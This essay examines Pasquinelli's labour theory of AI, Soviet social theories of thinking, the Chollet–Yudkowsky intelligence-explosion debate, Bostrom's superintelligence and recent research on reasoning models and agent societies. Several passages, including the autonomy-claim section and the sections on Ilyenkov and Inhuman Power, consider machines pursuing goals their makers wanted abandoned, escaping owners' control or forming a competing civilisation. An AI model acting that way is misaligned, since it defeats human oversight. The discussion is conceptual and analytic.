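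Pasquinelli compares today's models with industrial machines. A loom or a lathe can move in only a few ways, which suit one job. A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent quantities that fix its state. A bicycle has two by the usual count, while Pasquinelli counts every parameter of a model as one, so a model such as GPT can have more than a trillion. He argues that this is why the same kind of model can guide a robot arm, drive a car, translate a letter or describe a photograph. The comparison is loose, since a loom's parts move while it works but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Still, it conveys how little the builders have to decide in advance about what the machine will do.

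Babbage's inventor had to study a divided job before he could design a mechanism for it. In machine learning, the training procedure replaces much of that study and design. To automate translation, for example, engineers can train a model on millions of sentences and their translations. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation". A firm no longer needs a new inventor for each trade, because one procedure can turn records of almost any activity into a machine that reproduces it. This describes well what is new about machine learning, although people still design the procedure, choose the data and decide when the result is good enough.

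### The four forms of AI

*The Eye of the Master* won the Deutscher Memorial Prize, an award for Marxist writing, and Pasquinelli gave the prize lecture in London in November 2025. He said the book had focused mostly on the division of labour, and he wanted to combine this with other writers' explanations of automation, which point to conflict between workers and employers, techniques of measurement or the pursuit of profit. Pasquinelli thinks every machine under capitalism involves all four, and he matches each with a form of AI: microwork for conflict, social patterns for the division of labour, psychometrics for measurement and vector capital for profit.

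Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website for microwork, where firms pay freelancers small sums for small online tasks. Its workers played a large part in making ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train early deep networks. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called them "artificial artificial intelligence" because they did what the software couldn't. Pasquinelli treats them as the prototype for delivery riders, drivers and others who work through a platform. He adds that some people now have to buy AI output to do their jobs, and so pay to automate part of their own work.

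This part of the lecture corrects the impression that a model learns unaided from a library, but it fits less well with Pasquinelli's view of why firms automate. He says employers introduce machines where labour is expensive and workers resist, and he suggests that AI is meant to neutralise the hopes of social movements and knowledge workers. Programmers and translators may be expensive, but he doesn't show that their resistance prompted anyone to develop AI, or that its developers meant to neutralise those hopes.

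Pasquinelli's claim that models encode social patterns is the one closest to the book. He lists the components of an AI system: a worldwide mass of users and microworkers, a network connecting them, a data centre, the model it runs, and the model's training data. The system takes in human labour and culture and produces pieces of work, such as an email or a description of a picture. He concludes that models produce things by imitating the social division of labour, on which even writing an email depends. The collective worker now includes people who have never shared a workshop, and firms can trace this worker only as a pattern in data.

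Pasquinelli gave Anderson the example of taxi drivers, whose smartphones left traces of their journeys in data centres. Somebody eventually looked at the traces and saw a way to make money by automating the organisation of the trips. This is a convincing present-day example of the labour theory, because the data recorded the drivers' existing habits and the design of the software that now directs them was based on that data.

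Pasquinelli (2026), in *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, argues that once a model can do a task, employers and schools begin to treat it as a yardstick for human skill. His example is a 2023 comparison by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) between GPT's results and those of pupils who took its international test for fifteen-year-olds. He expects such comparisons to sort people into those whom AI can replace and those whom it can't, and thinks the middle class will probably lose more status than the working class. This fits well with the Babbage principle, because an employer who knows what a model can do also knows which skills are no longer worth a high wage. But an employer could use any effective machine as a yardstick, whatever mathematics it ran on, so the argument is about management and doesn't depend on what Rosenblatt's perceptron owed to mental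 testing.

Vector capital, which Pasquinelli also calls eigencapital, is the most original of the four forms and the least developed. Language models process text as tokens, fragments that may be shorter than a word, and firms charge customers by the token. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers like the one the Mark I made from an image. Pasquinelli treats tokens as the unit in which AI firms measure collective knowledge, and vectors as their means of calculating with it. The term "eigencapital" comes from the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who used it for the advantage or disadvantage that people get from their position across all the data that organisations hold on them.

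Pasquinelli defines a model's vector capital more precisely as the ratio between its parameters and the "dimension" of its dataset, presumably meaning the dataset's size. He says this ratio indicates how far living knowledge has become machine knowledge. It can't indicate that, as some hypothetical figures show.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.05 |
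| B | 200 billion | 4 trillion | 0.05 |
| C | 100 billion | 4 trillion | 0.025 |

Models A and B have the same ratio, although B was trained on twice as much text. Model C was trained on as much text as B but has half the ratio. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much human work has gone into a model. Pasquinelli wants it to capture relative surplus value, but calculating that requires hours and wages, and the ratio includes neither.

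The economic idea behind the term "vector capital" doesn't depend on the formula. A firm that owns a model trained on a large part of a society's writing can charge everyone else for access, an income economists call monopoly rent. Pasquinelli thinks this rent is unstable, because firms compete for new data and their models quickly lose value. Vector capital adds to the other three forms an explanation of who profits when a society's knowledge is held in a privately owned machine.

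### Kohlbry's review and the isomorphism problem

The lecture doesn't settle Kohlbry's question about the book, which was how relations at work concretely shape the design of AI. Kohlbry also saw a tension between the book's commitment to material history and its interest in scientific abstractions. In the book, Pasquinelli describes the neural network as the abstraction that "can best mirror, and therefore best capture, social cooperation". Kohlbry thinks this somewhat undercuts Pasquinelli's criticism of other histories, because he still accepts that AI takes its form from neural networks.

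In his reply of June 2024, Pasquinelli described the disagreement as part of a larger dispute among Marxists. Labour-form theorists trace the origin of technology to the way people work together. Value-form theorists start from commodities and money, and the strongest versions of their theory include the claim that the way capitalism makes unlike things exchangeable also shapes language, technology and thought. He accused Kohlbry of relying on value-form theory without saying so. Even if that is true, Kohlbry's question remains, because supporters of either theory would have to explain how an economic relation gets into the design of a machine.

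Pasquinelli then criticises a fallacy he finds on both sides. In the 1930s Franz Borkenau, writing for the Frankfurt School, derived the mechanical thinking of the scientific revolution directly from the division of labour. Henryk Grossmann objected that nobody could understand how labour affected science without looking at how the economy and technology connected them. Alfred Sohn-Rethel later linked the abstract concepts of Greek philosophy to the first coins, and Seb Franklin has more recently linked digital information to the form of value. Pasquinelli objects that these writers found two things with a similar shape and treated the similarity, or "isomorphism", as an explanation. He accepts analogies at the start of a hypothesis, but says scholars don't usually build a thesis from them.

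Seventeen months later, in the lecture, Pasquinelli said that there is a "structural isomorphism" between labour, automation and the commodity form. In mathematics, two things are isomorphic if their parts can be paired so that all the relevant relations match. For example, a seating plan is isomorphic to a dinner party if each name stands for one guest and neighbours on the plan are neighbours at the table. Pasquinelli probably means something looser, since he had just said that the structures appear "somehow" to share a deep similarity. But he is still asserting the kind of resemblance he had warned against.

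Pasquinelli can defend the part about labour and automation. He warned against using resemblance as an explanation, but here he can point to a cause, because engineers train a model on records of human work until its output resembles them. This copying would explain the resemblance, so he wouldn't need to infer from the resemblance that copying took place.

But models learn to copy the products of work, which don't always show how people divided it. If one translator produces a letter alone, and a translator, an editor and a proofreader in another office produce the same letter, a model can't learn from the text that the labour was divided differently. Some records do preserve the organisation of work, such as the taxi drivers' routes or a log of who changed which line of a computer program. For ordinary writing, Pasquinelli would have to show that the division of labour leaves a trace in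 the finished text and that the model picks it up.

He might answer that this is too narrow an understanding of the division of labour. In the lecture he writes that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large", meaning a configuration of relations. On that definition, the isomorphism holds for anything a model can learn, including the orbits of the planets, so we learn nothing from it about work in particular.

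The commodity form is harder to defend. Pasquinelli describes no process that would transfer it into a model's parameters, and his claim is very close to the one he rejected when Franklin made it. Firms sell AI output by the token, which makes the output a commodity but doesn't show that the model encodes the commodity form, just as selling bread doesn't give the oven the structure of money. He can therefore hold both positions only if he weakens the later one. He could keep the link between labour and automation as a causal claim that needs more evidence, and treat the commodity form as a hypothesis. His own standard also supports Kohlbry's request for the missing steps, because Grossmann, whom he cites with approval, made a similar request of Borkenau.

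### "Average" and "superhuman"

The publicity text for the book on Pasquinelli's website calls the idea that AI may become autonomous or "sentient" "pure fantasy" and says the purpose of algorithms "remains blind automation". The book's concluding chapter contains neither the phrase "pure fantasy" nor the word "superintelligence", so it is safer not to treat the publicity text as the book's argument. The book is certainly hostile to the industry's claims about intelligence, though. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes the words "corporate propaganda" from it as typical of critical writing on AI, and objects that the question of whether AI is intelligent is far from settled.

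Pasquinelli's 2026 essay in issue 32 of the magazine *Electra* is a better source for his views. He writes that AI "is not a manifestation of superintelligence", and says that both enthusiasts and prophets of doom believe it is. In a footnote he gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an example of "techno-apocalyptic" speculation, but he doesn't discuss Bostrom's arguments. He says AI mechanises the "average intelligence" of a society. He describes it as a statistical model of the average human being, "purged of extremes and anomalous behaviour".

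Later in the essay, Pasquinelli does call AI superhuman, because "it embodies culture as a collective actor". He identifies this actor with Marx's *Gesamtarbeiter*, the collective worker.

However, an average person and a collective worker have very different abilities. Suppose a society has equal numbers of doctors, lawyers and engineers, who each score 90 out of 100 on questions from their own field and 30 on questions from the other two. Each person's average is (90 + 30 + 30) ÷ 3 = 50, but the group scores 90 in every field if each question goes to the right specialist. Marx's collective worker is this group, while a machine with the society's average intelligence would score only 50.

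A language model can behave like either, depending on the context. It estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, rather than averaging texts. Suppose that three in ten people who mention the capital of Australia wrongly call it Sydney. With no other context, a model might give Sydney a probability of about 0.3. If the text so far reads like a geography textbook, where this mistake is rare, the probability should fall close to zero. The context then has the same effect as sending the question to a specialist. The prediction is still statistical, as Pasquinelli says, but it summarises what people write in that context, and those people may be the best in their field.

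Pasquinelli seems to expect better than average results. In the same essay he says AI will inevitably excel in any educational test, because schools have made exams so anonymous and formal that they suit a machine. But a model of the average pupil would get average marks. His position would be consistent if he dropped the word "average" and said that a model draws on the abilities of a whole society. Such a system could outdo any individual across all fields combined and still fall short of superintelligence, because a score of 90 in every field would only match the specialists in each.

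### The ceiling, dependence and autonomy claims

Pasquinelli's case against superintelligence combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The ceiling claim is that a system trained on human work can't exceed human, or average human, ability. The dependence claim is that AI must keep drawing on living human labour to work and improve. The autonomy claim is that a system made from social labour can't pursue ends of its own against its makers.

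The history of automation supports only the starting point of the ceiling claim, which is that training data record what people have done. To get a ceiling, Pasquinelli also has to assume that a model can only repeat its data, that it gains nothing by combining different people's knowledge, and that it can learn only from human examples. The collective worker contradicts the assumption about combining knowledge, at least if the ceiling is what one person can do. Pasquinelli told Anderson that a model trained on a museum's paintings can generate "unseen artifacts" as well as recognise patterns in the collection. This means that a model isn't confined to repetition, though it doesn't refute the ceiling claim, because something new isn't necessarily better. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check challenges the assumption about examples, because the check can reward a solution that no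 person has found.

The ceiling claim is strongest where people's conventions decide what is correct. Pasquinelli calls the intelligence of AI "sociomorphic", meaning that it is shaped by rules people share, such as which plants they call trees. English speakers as a whole can't be wrong about what "tree" means in English, so no machine could know this better than they do. However, a bridge stands or falls regardless of what most engineers expected, and a mathematical proof can be valid even if nobody has thought of it. Human opinion doesn't set the standard in fields like these, so a machine could in principle come closer to it than people have.

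Pasquinelli argues for the dependence claim in most detail. People keep changing how they divide their work, so a machine that captured the old arrangement becomes outdated, and AI firms constantly need fresh data. He argues that models can't supply this data because of model collapse, the decline in performance of generative models trained on AI-generated content. As that content spreads across the web, uncontaminated human writing becomes scarcer and more valuable, and he suggests the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing line. He compares the process to Marx's falling rate of profit, in which capitalists undermine their profits by replacing the workers whose labour produces them.

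To show that this dependence is unavoidable, Pasquinelli has to assume that a useful model must keep up with society, that only living people can provide the new information, and that engineers can't filter or check machine-made data well enough to use it. These assumptions are more plausible for predicting what clothes people will buy, which requires knowing what they wear now, than for proving theorems, which doesn't obviously require current information about society. He also says that model collapse is making the output of language models increasingly inconsistent, but the lecture contains no measurements to support this.

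Pasquinelli does not argue directly for the autonomy claim in the lecture. He says that automation is "never autonomous", but he explains this by its critical dependence on living labour and the evolution of society, which repeats the dependence claim. In the publicity text, "autonomous" means something close to "sentient", a word that became attached to Google's chatbot LaMDA. A different sense matters for an escaping agent, because a machine might need people for its data and feel nothing, yet still pursue a goal that its makers wanted it to abandon.

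To rule this out, Pasquinelli would have to show that a machine can only have the purpose its builders intended, and that it will always pursue that purpose in a way they accept. Marx's factory gives little support for either premise, because dead labour there depends entirely on living labour and still commands it. A Marxist can reply that the capitalist uses the machine to command the workers. That fairly describes a power loom, but it doesn't show that the owner of a more capable machine would keep control of it.

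In Pasquinelli's account of the gig economy, where people find short jobs through apps, algorithms now manage delivery riders and drivers. He says in the book that the robot replaced the master before the worker. The algorithms serve the companies that own them, so they aren't agents with ends of their own. But he also calls for a culture that "never entirely relinquishes agency and intelligence to automation", which implies that people could relinquish them.

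### Why origins do not set limits

We can't tell how well a machine can perform just from knowing where its design came from. Babbage's Difference Engine copied the order in which de Prony's human adders performed their additions, but Babbage had no reason to copy their tiredness, mistakes or writing speed, because these weren't part of the procedure. Today a cheap calculator can add faster than any person, although human computers did the job first.

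The limits of a large model are harder to know than those of a calculator. *The Labor Theory of AI* (Tarnoff, 2025), a review of Pasquinelli's book, has a subtitle suggesting that AI may be the first attempt to automate labour "that even its creators don't fully comprehend". Babbage knew what each wheel of his engine was for, but nobody can work out what a model will be able to do by inspecting a trillion parameters one by one, so engineers have to test it. A history of where the parameters came from can help engineers decide what to test for, but they still have to run the tests.

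Pasquinelli's best reply is that a model, unlike a calculator, still contains its origin. Whatever weavers contributed to its design, a loom consists of wood and iron, whereas a language model's abilities lie in parameters that training has fitted to what people wrote. If people had worked and written differently, the same training procedure would have produced a different model. Levant reads the book this way, tracing the intelligence of AI to knowledge that people express in their collective behaviour and that algorithms encode. In the book's last chapter, Pasquinelli calls any technology the "crystallization" of a social process, and says that problems arise when it "ossifies" past hierarchies and repeats them. In the lecture, he finds the division of labour in the architecture and products of AI as well as in its genealogy.

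This is true, and it has practical consequences. A model trained on the decisions of managers who preferred to hire men is likely to repeat that preference, and someone who knows this history knows what to check. But people can do new things with what they have inherited. English speakers got their words and grammar from other people, and they still say things nobody has said before. To show that a model is limited by where its material came from, Pasquinelli would have to identify something it can't do with that material, and the metaphor of a crystal doesn't do this.

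Pasquinelli's phrase "the automation of automation" makes his argument harder to defend. If a training procedure now does much of the inventor's work, people still have to provide mainly the record of their own activity. Engineers can test whether a machine could provide part of that record too.

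## Whether intelligence belongs to individuals or to societies

A tradition in Soviet psychology and philosophy held that thinking is entirely social. This gives Pasquinelli's claim a deeper basis than the history of factories can, because someone could accept his whole history of machines and still believe that each person has intelligence separately. On that individual view, people learn from one another and pool their results, but every act of thinking happens in one head, and a good enough machine could do it too. The Soviet view might also rule out superintelligence, at least if a superintelligence has to be a single machine that thinks by itself.

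### Learning to think with other people

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) argued that the mental abilities unique to humans, such as reasoning or deliberately memorising something, begin as relations between people. One of his examples is how an infant learns to point. The infant reaches for a toy that is too far away, and the mother takes the outstretched hand as a request and fetches the toy. At first the movement means something only to her. After many repetitions, the child starts to direct the movement at her, and the reach shrinks into a pointing gesture.

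Vygotsky generalised from such cases that every higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. Speech develops this way. Adults use words to direct a small child, who learns to direct them in the same way. A few years later the child talks aloud while doing a puzzle, giving itself the kind of instructions adults used to give. This talk gradually becomes silent, and Vygotsky thought that much of adult thinking consists of such inner speech.

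The Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) found support for this in a school for deaf-blind children that opened at Zagorsk, near Moscow, in 1963. *Ascent toward the ideal* quotes him comparing the children's slow acquisition of human abilities to a film in slow motion. *The philosophical disability of reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) retells his story about Alexander Suvorov, a pupil who went on to Moscow University and a doctorate in psychology. A student asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed if, as materialists say, everything in the mind comes through the senses. He replied that deaf-blind people do see and hear, with the eyes of their friends and of all humankind. Ilyenkov generalised this idea in *Idols and Ideals* (1968). Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* quotes him as writing that to see the world like a human is to see it through the eyes of all other people.

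Suvorov's career is good evidence that a person can do without sight and hearing if other people bring him into their activities. It doesn't show that the brain is unimportant, because he also had a human brain, and an animal without one would not have earned a doctorate from the same schooling.

Vygotsky's account also allows for a solitary thinker. Once children have acquired a mental function through their dealings with others, they can exercise it alone, just as a shipwrecked mathematician can go on proving theorems. A follower of Vygotsky could say that something similar has happened to a language model, if it has absorbed ways of reasoning from what people wrote. Ruling out a machine that thinks on its own requires the stronger claim that thinking remains social even when nobody else is present.

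### Ilyenkov's condition for a thinking machine

Ilyenkov made that claim in his criticism of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By the 1960s, its Soviet enthusiasts were presenting it as a successor to philosophy. Ilyenkov feared that counting and formal rules would displace the kind of thinking a communist society needed, though, as Chukhrov points out, he did not object to computers as an aid to thought.

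Ilyenkov set out his view of thinking machines in a 1966 essay, *Machine and Human: Cybernetics and Philosophy*, written with two former students, Alexander Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov. Spivakov (2021), in *Мыслящая плесень, распластанная на камнях далеких планет* ("Thinking mould spread over the stones of distant planets"), quotes it at length. The three argued that engineers can't transfer thinking out of the human being because it was never inside one. It belongs to what they called the body of civilisation, which includes all human bodies and everything people have made for one another. An individual carries out the thinking, but as a function of this larger body. Similarly, a signature on a cheque moves money only because there are banks. In their view, a brain cut off from civilisation, whether natural or a perfect copy, would think no more than a telegraph pole or the mould of Spivakov's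 title.

The essay then considers two ways a machine might think after all. Engineers could build an entire machine civilisation with its own history. Ilyenkov and his co-authors wrote that putting even a human-level mind into a single machine means creating such a civilisation, which would compete with ours. Alternatively, engineers could build one complete artificial body and let it grow up among people. It would need all the organs through which a living person takes in an existing culture.

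Spivakov says they raised these possibilities only to dismiss them. They objected that an artificial body would need the organs of sexual love. They regarded this as more than a technical difficulty, because people with such organs can already produce new thinking bodies, which makes the project pointless. Even if the project is pointless, however, it could still be possible.

Ilyenkov satirised the machine civilisation in *The Mystery of the Black Box*, a story he included in *Idols and Ideals*. An inventor named Adam Adamich builds a society of machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on Earth. Its program requires it to keep improving, but there is nothing left to hear. The machines can't cope with this contradiction and take as their ideal an empty black box, which no contradiction can disturb. In the end they decide together to destroy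 themselves. The story mocks the hope that a machine society could get by without contradiction, but a fictional failure can't show that every such society would fail. Spivakov also notes the inventor's odd last observation that, for an instant, the machine's eyes seemed to flash with something like the light of reason.

Chukhrov and Spivakov interpret Ilyenkov's view of thinking machines differently. Chukhrov presents him as explaining why algorithms could never reproduce reason, yet she also reports that, in his view, anyone who wanted to reproduce it would have to create a whole independent machine civilisation. Spivakov finds her interpretation somewhat inaccurate. He considers Ilyenkov a subtle kind of functionalist, someone who defines thinking by what it does and not by what it is made of.

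The passages they cite support Spivakov on this point. Ilyenkov and his co-authors stated a condition, said how demanding it was, and ridiculed the people who hoped to get around it. A separate argument comes closest to claiming impossibility. They held that real thinking happens when a contradiction forces a mind to rebuild its own way of operating, so no fixed list of steps can capture it. This is a serious objection to the rule-following programs of the 1960s, but it applies less clearly to a system whose training repeatedly changes it in response to its mistakes. Most language models, however, stop changing once training ends, and would fail Ilyenkov's test when they meet a contradiction later.

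Ilyenkov's Soviet opponents Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul drew the opposite conclusion from the same Marxist premise. They argued that if the social system produces consciousness, the system can also model it. Chukhrov defends Ilyenkov by replying that they still located consciousness in the brain and its reflexes, with society as an extension. This may be a fair criticism of what they wrote, but it doesn't defeat their inference. Social activity would be easier to copy than a soul inside each person, because it happens in the open, where people can describe it, record it and let newcomers join in.

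Ilyenkov identified capitalism as something that already fitted the fear of intelligent machines escaping control. He and his co-authors described it as a vast machine made up of millions of smaller ones, cleverer and more powerful than any individual caught up in it. So although he denied that an isolated brain could think, he accepted that a social system could outsmart every human being.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on intelligence explosions

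François Chollet, then a Google engineer best known for the programming library Keras, reached a similar view of the brain in 2017 without drawing on Marx. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* was about a scenario I. J. Good had described in the 1960s, in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass human intelligence.

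Chollet replied that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment and, above all, a civilisation. He argued that a human who grew up without other people would be little more than a clever ape, because most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. Improving one brain therefore improves only a small part of the system. He pointed out that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation does improve itself, but Chollet thought it did so at a roughly steady pace, because each scientific advance takes more effort than the last and growing resources only offset that extra effort.

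Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a reply within weeks. Chollet had said that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, much as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answered that the human problem is far more general, which is why people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that had become superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself.

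The comparison with other animals is powerful because it holds civilisation fixed. A chimpanzee raised in a human family grows up with the same house, language and picture books as the children, but it never learns physics. The difference must lie largely in the brain, and a modest difference in brains was enough to make civilisation possible. Chollet is right that most of what a physicist can do comes from other people, but that doesn't mean a better brain would add little, because brains differ in how much they can learn from the same civilisation.

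Yudkowsky also objected, as he had since before this exchange, that the record of human science comes from a period in which scientists' brains hardly changed. We can learn from it what happens when more people of the same kind work on harder problems, but much less about what happens when the workers themselves get better.

The underlying disagreement is whether each improvement makes the next one harder or easier. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100 on some scale, and its first round of self-improvement adds 10. If every later round adds half as much as the round before, the total never reaches 120. If every round adds 10, growth is steady, as Chollet expected. If every round adds one and a half times as much as the last, the system passes 1,200 after ten rounds. We can't tell which of these is correct from the claim that intelligence is social, because a society can face diminishing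 returns just as a solitary genius can.

Chollet has since changed some of these views. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills, a definition that can apply to an individual machine. He also now expects human-level AI sooner than he once did, and in 2025 he co-founded Ndea to build it. He still rejects the idea that intelligence can rise without limit. If intelligence is an efficiency, it has a maximum, and he has compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where the gains eventually become tiny. But he grants that machines will have other advantages over people, including speed and memory. A system that learned only slightly more efficiently than a person, but thought a thousand times faster and forgot nothing, could still far outperform people.

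### Bostrom's performance test

Such a system would count as superintelligent for Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) judges an intellect only by its performance and deliberately leaves open how it works and whether it is conscious. The main argument for this approach is that a system able to invent weapons or run companies better than any human organisation would have the same effects on the world whether or not philosophers call what it does thinking. Even if Ilyenkov's argument succeeds completely in showing that an isolated machine doesn't think, it doesn't establish a limit on what the machine can do.

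Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: one that does what a human mind does but much faster, one that is better in quality, and one that is collective. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. If the comparison were with one person instead, superintelligence would have existed for centuries, because the members of a large university together know more than any one person in almost every subject.

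Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with an imaginary planet called MegaEarth, which has our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre is born once in every 10 billion people, a world of 7 billion people has fewer than one on average. MegaEarth has 7 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 10 billion = 700,000 of them alive at once. Although nobody there is cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth, Bostrom thinks their civilisation as a whole would be superintelligent. He expects a collective to do best on problems that split into parts, so that members can work separately and check the results. Calculating de Prony's logarithm tables was a problem of this kind. Bostrom adds that if the members are integrated closely enough, the collective may become a single mind.

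A social theory of intelligence can accept all of this. If people owe their abilities mainly to the society around them, a larger or better organised society should be more capable, and nothing in Vygotsky, Ilyenkov or Chollet's essay sets a maximum size. Marx's collective worker was already more capable than any of its members. The theory does count against the idea of an isolated mind that becomes superintelligent by studying itself, with no tools, data or colleagues. Actual AI systems have never been this isolated. Developers train them on a civilisation's writing and increasingly connect them to its tools and to each other.

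Performance is a less clear test in fields such as law or poetry, where human conventions set the standard, just as they set the meaning of the word "tree". This problem mostly doesn't arise in engineering, medicine and military planning.

### Arguments inside a reasoning model

In 2026 a group of researchers, several of them at Google, argued that AI systems have started to develop a social life of their own. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary language models. They then used another model to check each chain of working for signs of conversation, such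 as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, or disagreeing and then reconciling the views.

The reasoning models' working resembled a discussion between people much more than ordinary models' working did. After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept re-examining assumptions.

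A model that judges text may detect voices that aren't there. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on transcripts of 1,196 real debates and discussions with the speakers' names removed. It assigned the words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers, but only 69 per cent with four. The finding that reasoning models produce more conversation-like text is therefore more reliable than any exact count of voices.

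To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened or weakened it while the model attempted 1,024 puzzles. Each puzzle required the model to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles without intervention, 54.8 per cent with the pattern strengthened and 23.8 per cent with it weakened.

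Strengthening one such pattern doubled the model's accuracy, which is impressive, but weakening it made the model less conversational and lowered its accuracy by only 3.3 points. The model therefore kept most of its existing ability with less internal debate. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its answers more often, and Kim and colleagues estimate that part of the gain came through such habits. An engineer might explain the whole effect as better checking, without referring to a society.

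Their training experiments are more relevant to where the conversation comes from. They took a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and rewarded it for correct answers to the number puzzles and for using the right format, but not for conversation. Over 250 training steps its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and its output began to include self-questioning and arguments between voices, though reconciliation hardly increased. The researchers also trained copies of the model on examples written as either a dialogue or a monologue, with the same problems and correct answers, before starting reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version got about 38 per cent right and the monologue version 28. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40 per cent for dialogue and about 18 for monologue.

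These models argued without being told to, but they had already learned from human text, which is full of arguments. The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning favoured this social habit because it worked. That supports Vygotsky's idea that reasoning can be a conversation inside one thinker. It also supports the idea that one machine can take over the procedure, since all the voices ran on a single set of parameters. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the model simulates a group or a mind that is itself simulating a group. The training runs used small models on simple tasks, so they don't establish that the strongest systems depend on conversation to the same extent.

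### Many agents at once

James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, two of the same researchers, draw a larger conclusion with the theorist Benjamin Bratton in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay in *Science*. They say the idea of one titanic mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, including language and writing. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people and a larger number of AI agents forming something that grows like a city.

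Evans and colleagues describe how an agent could divide a hard problem among copies of itself and combine their results. A copy that got stuck could set up its own team. They note that today's reasoning models still produce a single conversation, like the transcript of a town meeting, whereas effective human groups also have specialists and hierarchies. Social scientists have studied such arrangements for a century, but almost nobody has applied their findings to AI reasoning.

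A calculation that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows what such a group could gain. Suppose three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority is almost never wrong. But if all the advisers make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time however many there are. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, so a million of them may add much less than a million different people would. They could still gain by dividing up a task or by checking each other's work with an external test, such as whether a program runs.

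The prediction that the next leap will also be plural rests mostly on precedents involving humans, who can't copy themselves or merge their memories. People need courts and markets partly because they can't read each other's minds. AI agents have fewer of these limits, so they might be easier than people to combine into a tightly unified system. Evans and colleagues mention that a corporation can act as one body that no individual member fully controls. A plural intelligence could therefore still behave as a single agent towards everyone outside it.

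They say that humans will remain part of these systems and should build institutions in which different AIs check one another. The proposal is sensible, but the social theory of intelligence doesn't guarantee that humans will remain. Even if thinking requires a society, that society might not have to include people.

### Whether machines could form Ilyenkov's civilisation

Today's agents are not the independent civilisation that Ilyenkov and his co-authors had in mind. People supply their electricity, hardware and language, and usually their goals. According to Chukhrov's summary, Ilyenkov thought that a human thinker draws on a body with senses, practical activity, and other people of every generation. Agents on a shared network have some practical activity and some contact with one another. Their history is very short, though they can leave programs and notes for later agents, which is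 roughly how a culture begins. Evans and colleagues claim only "embryonic glimpses" of a machine society in places such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These shortcomings are all matters of degree, and nothing in the passages that Spivakov quotes rules out machines overcoming them.

Ilyenkov's alternative, the artificial body that grows up among people, looks more remote if it needs every human organ, but that requirement is hard to reconcile with the school at Zagorsk. Suvorov lacked two of the main senses through which people take in a culture, and Ilyenkov celebrated him as proof that other senses could make up for them. If a person can enter human culture through touch and shared activity, Ilyenkov needs a reason why a machine couldn't enter it by some other partial route. He could answer that a language model learns about human life only from text, whereas Suvorov's teachers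 lived and worked with him. That difference is real, but it shrinks as people give agents practical work to do alongside them.

The mixed systems that Evans and colleagues foresee fit neither of Ilyenkov's possibilities, because the machines in them neither form a separate civilisation nor grow up as individuals with human bodies. In his terms, they would be new organs in the existing body of civilisation. The thinking would still belong to civilisation as a whole, which might become far more capable. Bostrom would call it a collective superintelligence if it became capable enough, and Ilyenkov would have no reason to deny that it thinks.

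If machines instead built a society that no longer needed people, they would meet the condition in its original form, and Ilyenkov would have to accept that they think. His 1966 essay had already described such a civilisation as a competitor to ours.

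## Marxists who expect machines to replace human labour entirely

Ilyenkov and his co-authors raised the idea of a machine civilisation mainly to dismiss it. In *Inhuman Power*, the media scholars Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) think capitalism could lead to something similar. They regard AI as an "ultimate weapon for capital" and argue that, on its present course, it will either make humanity obsolete or turn people into "transhumans" who work for a wage until the heat death of the universe. They think only a communist revolution can prevent this.

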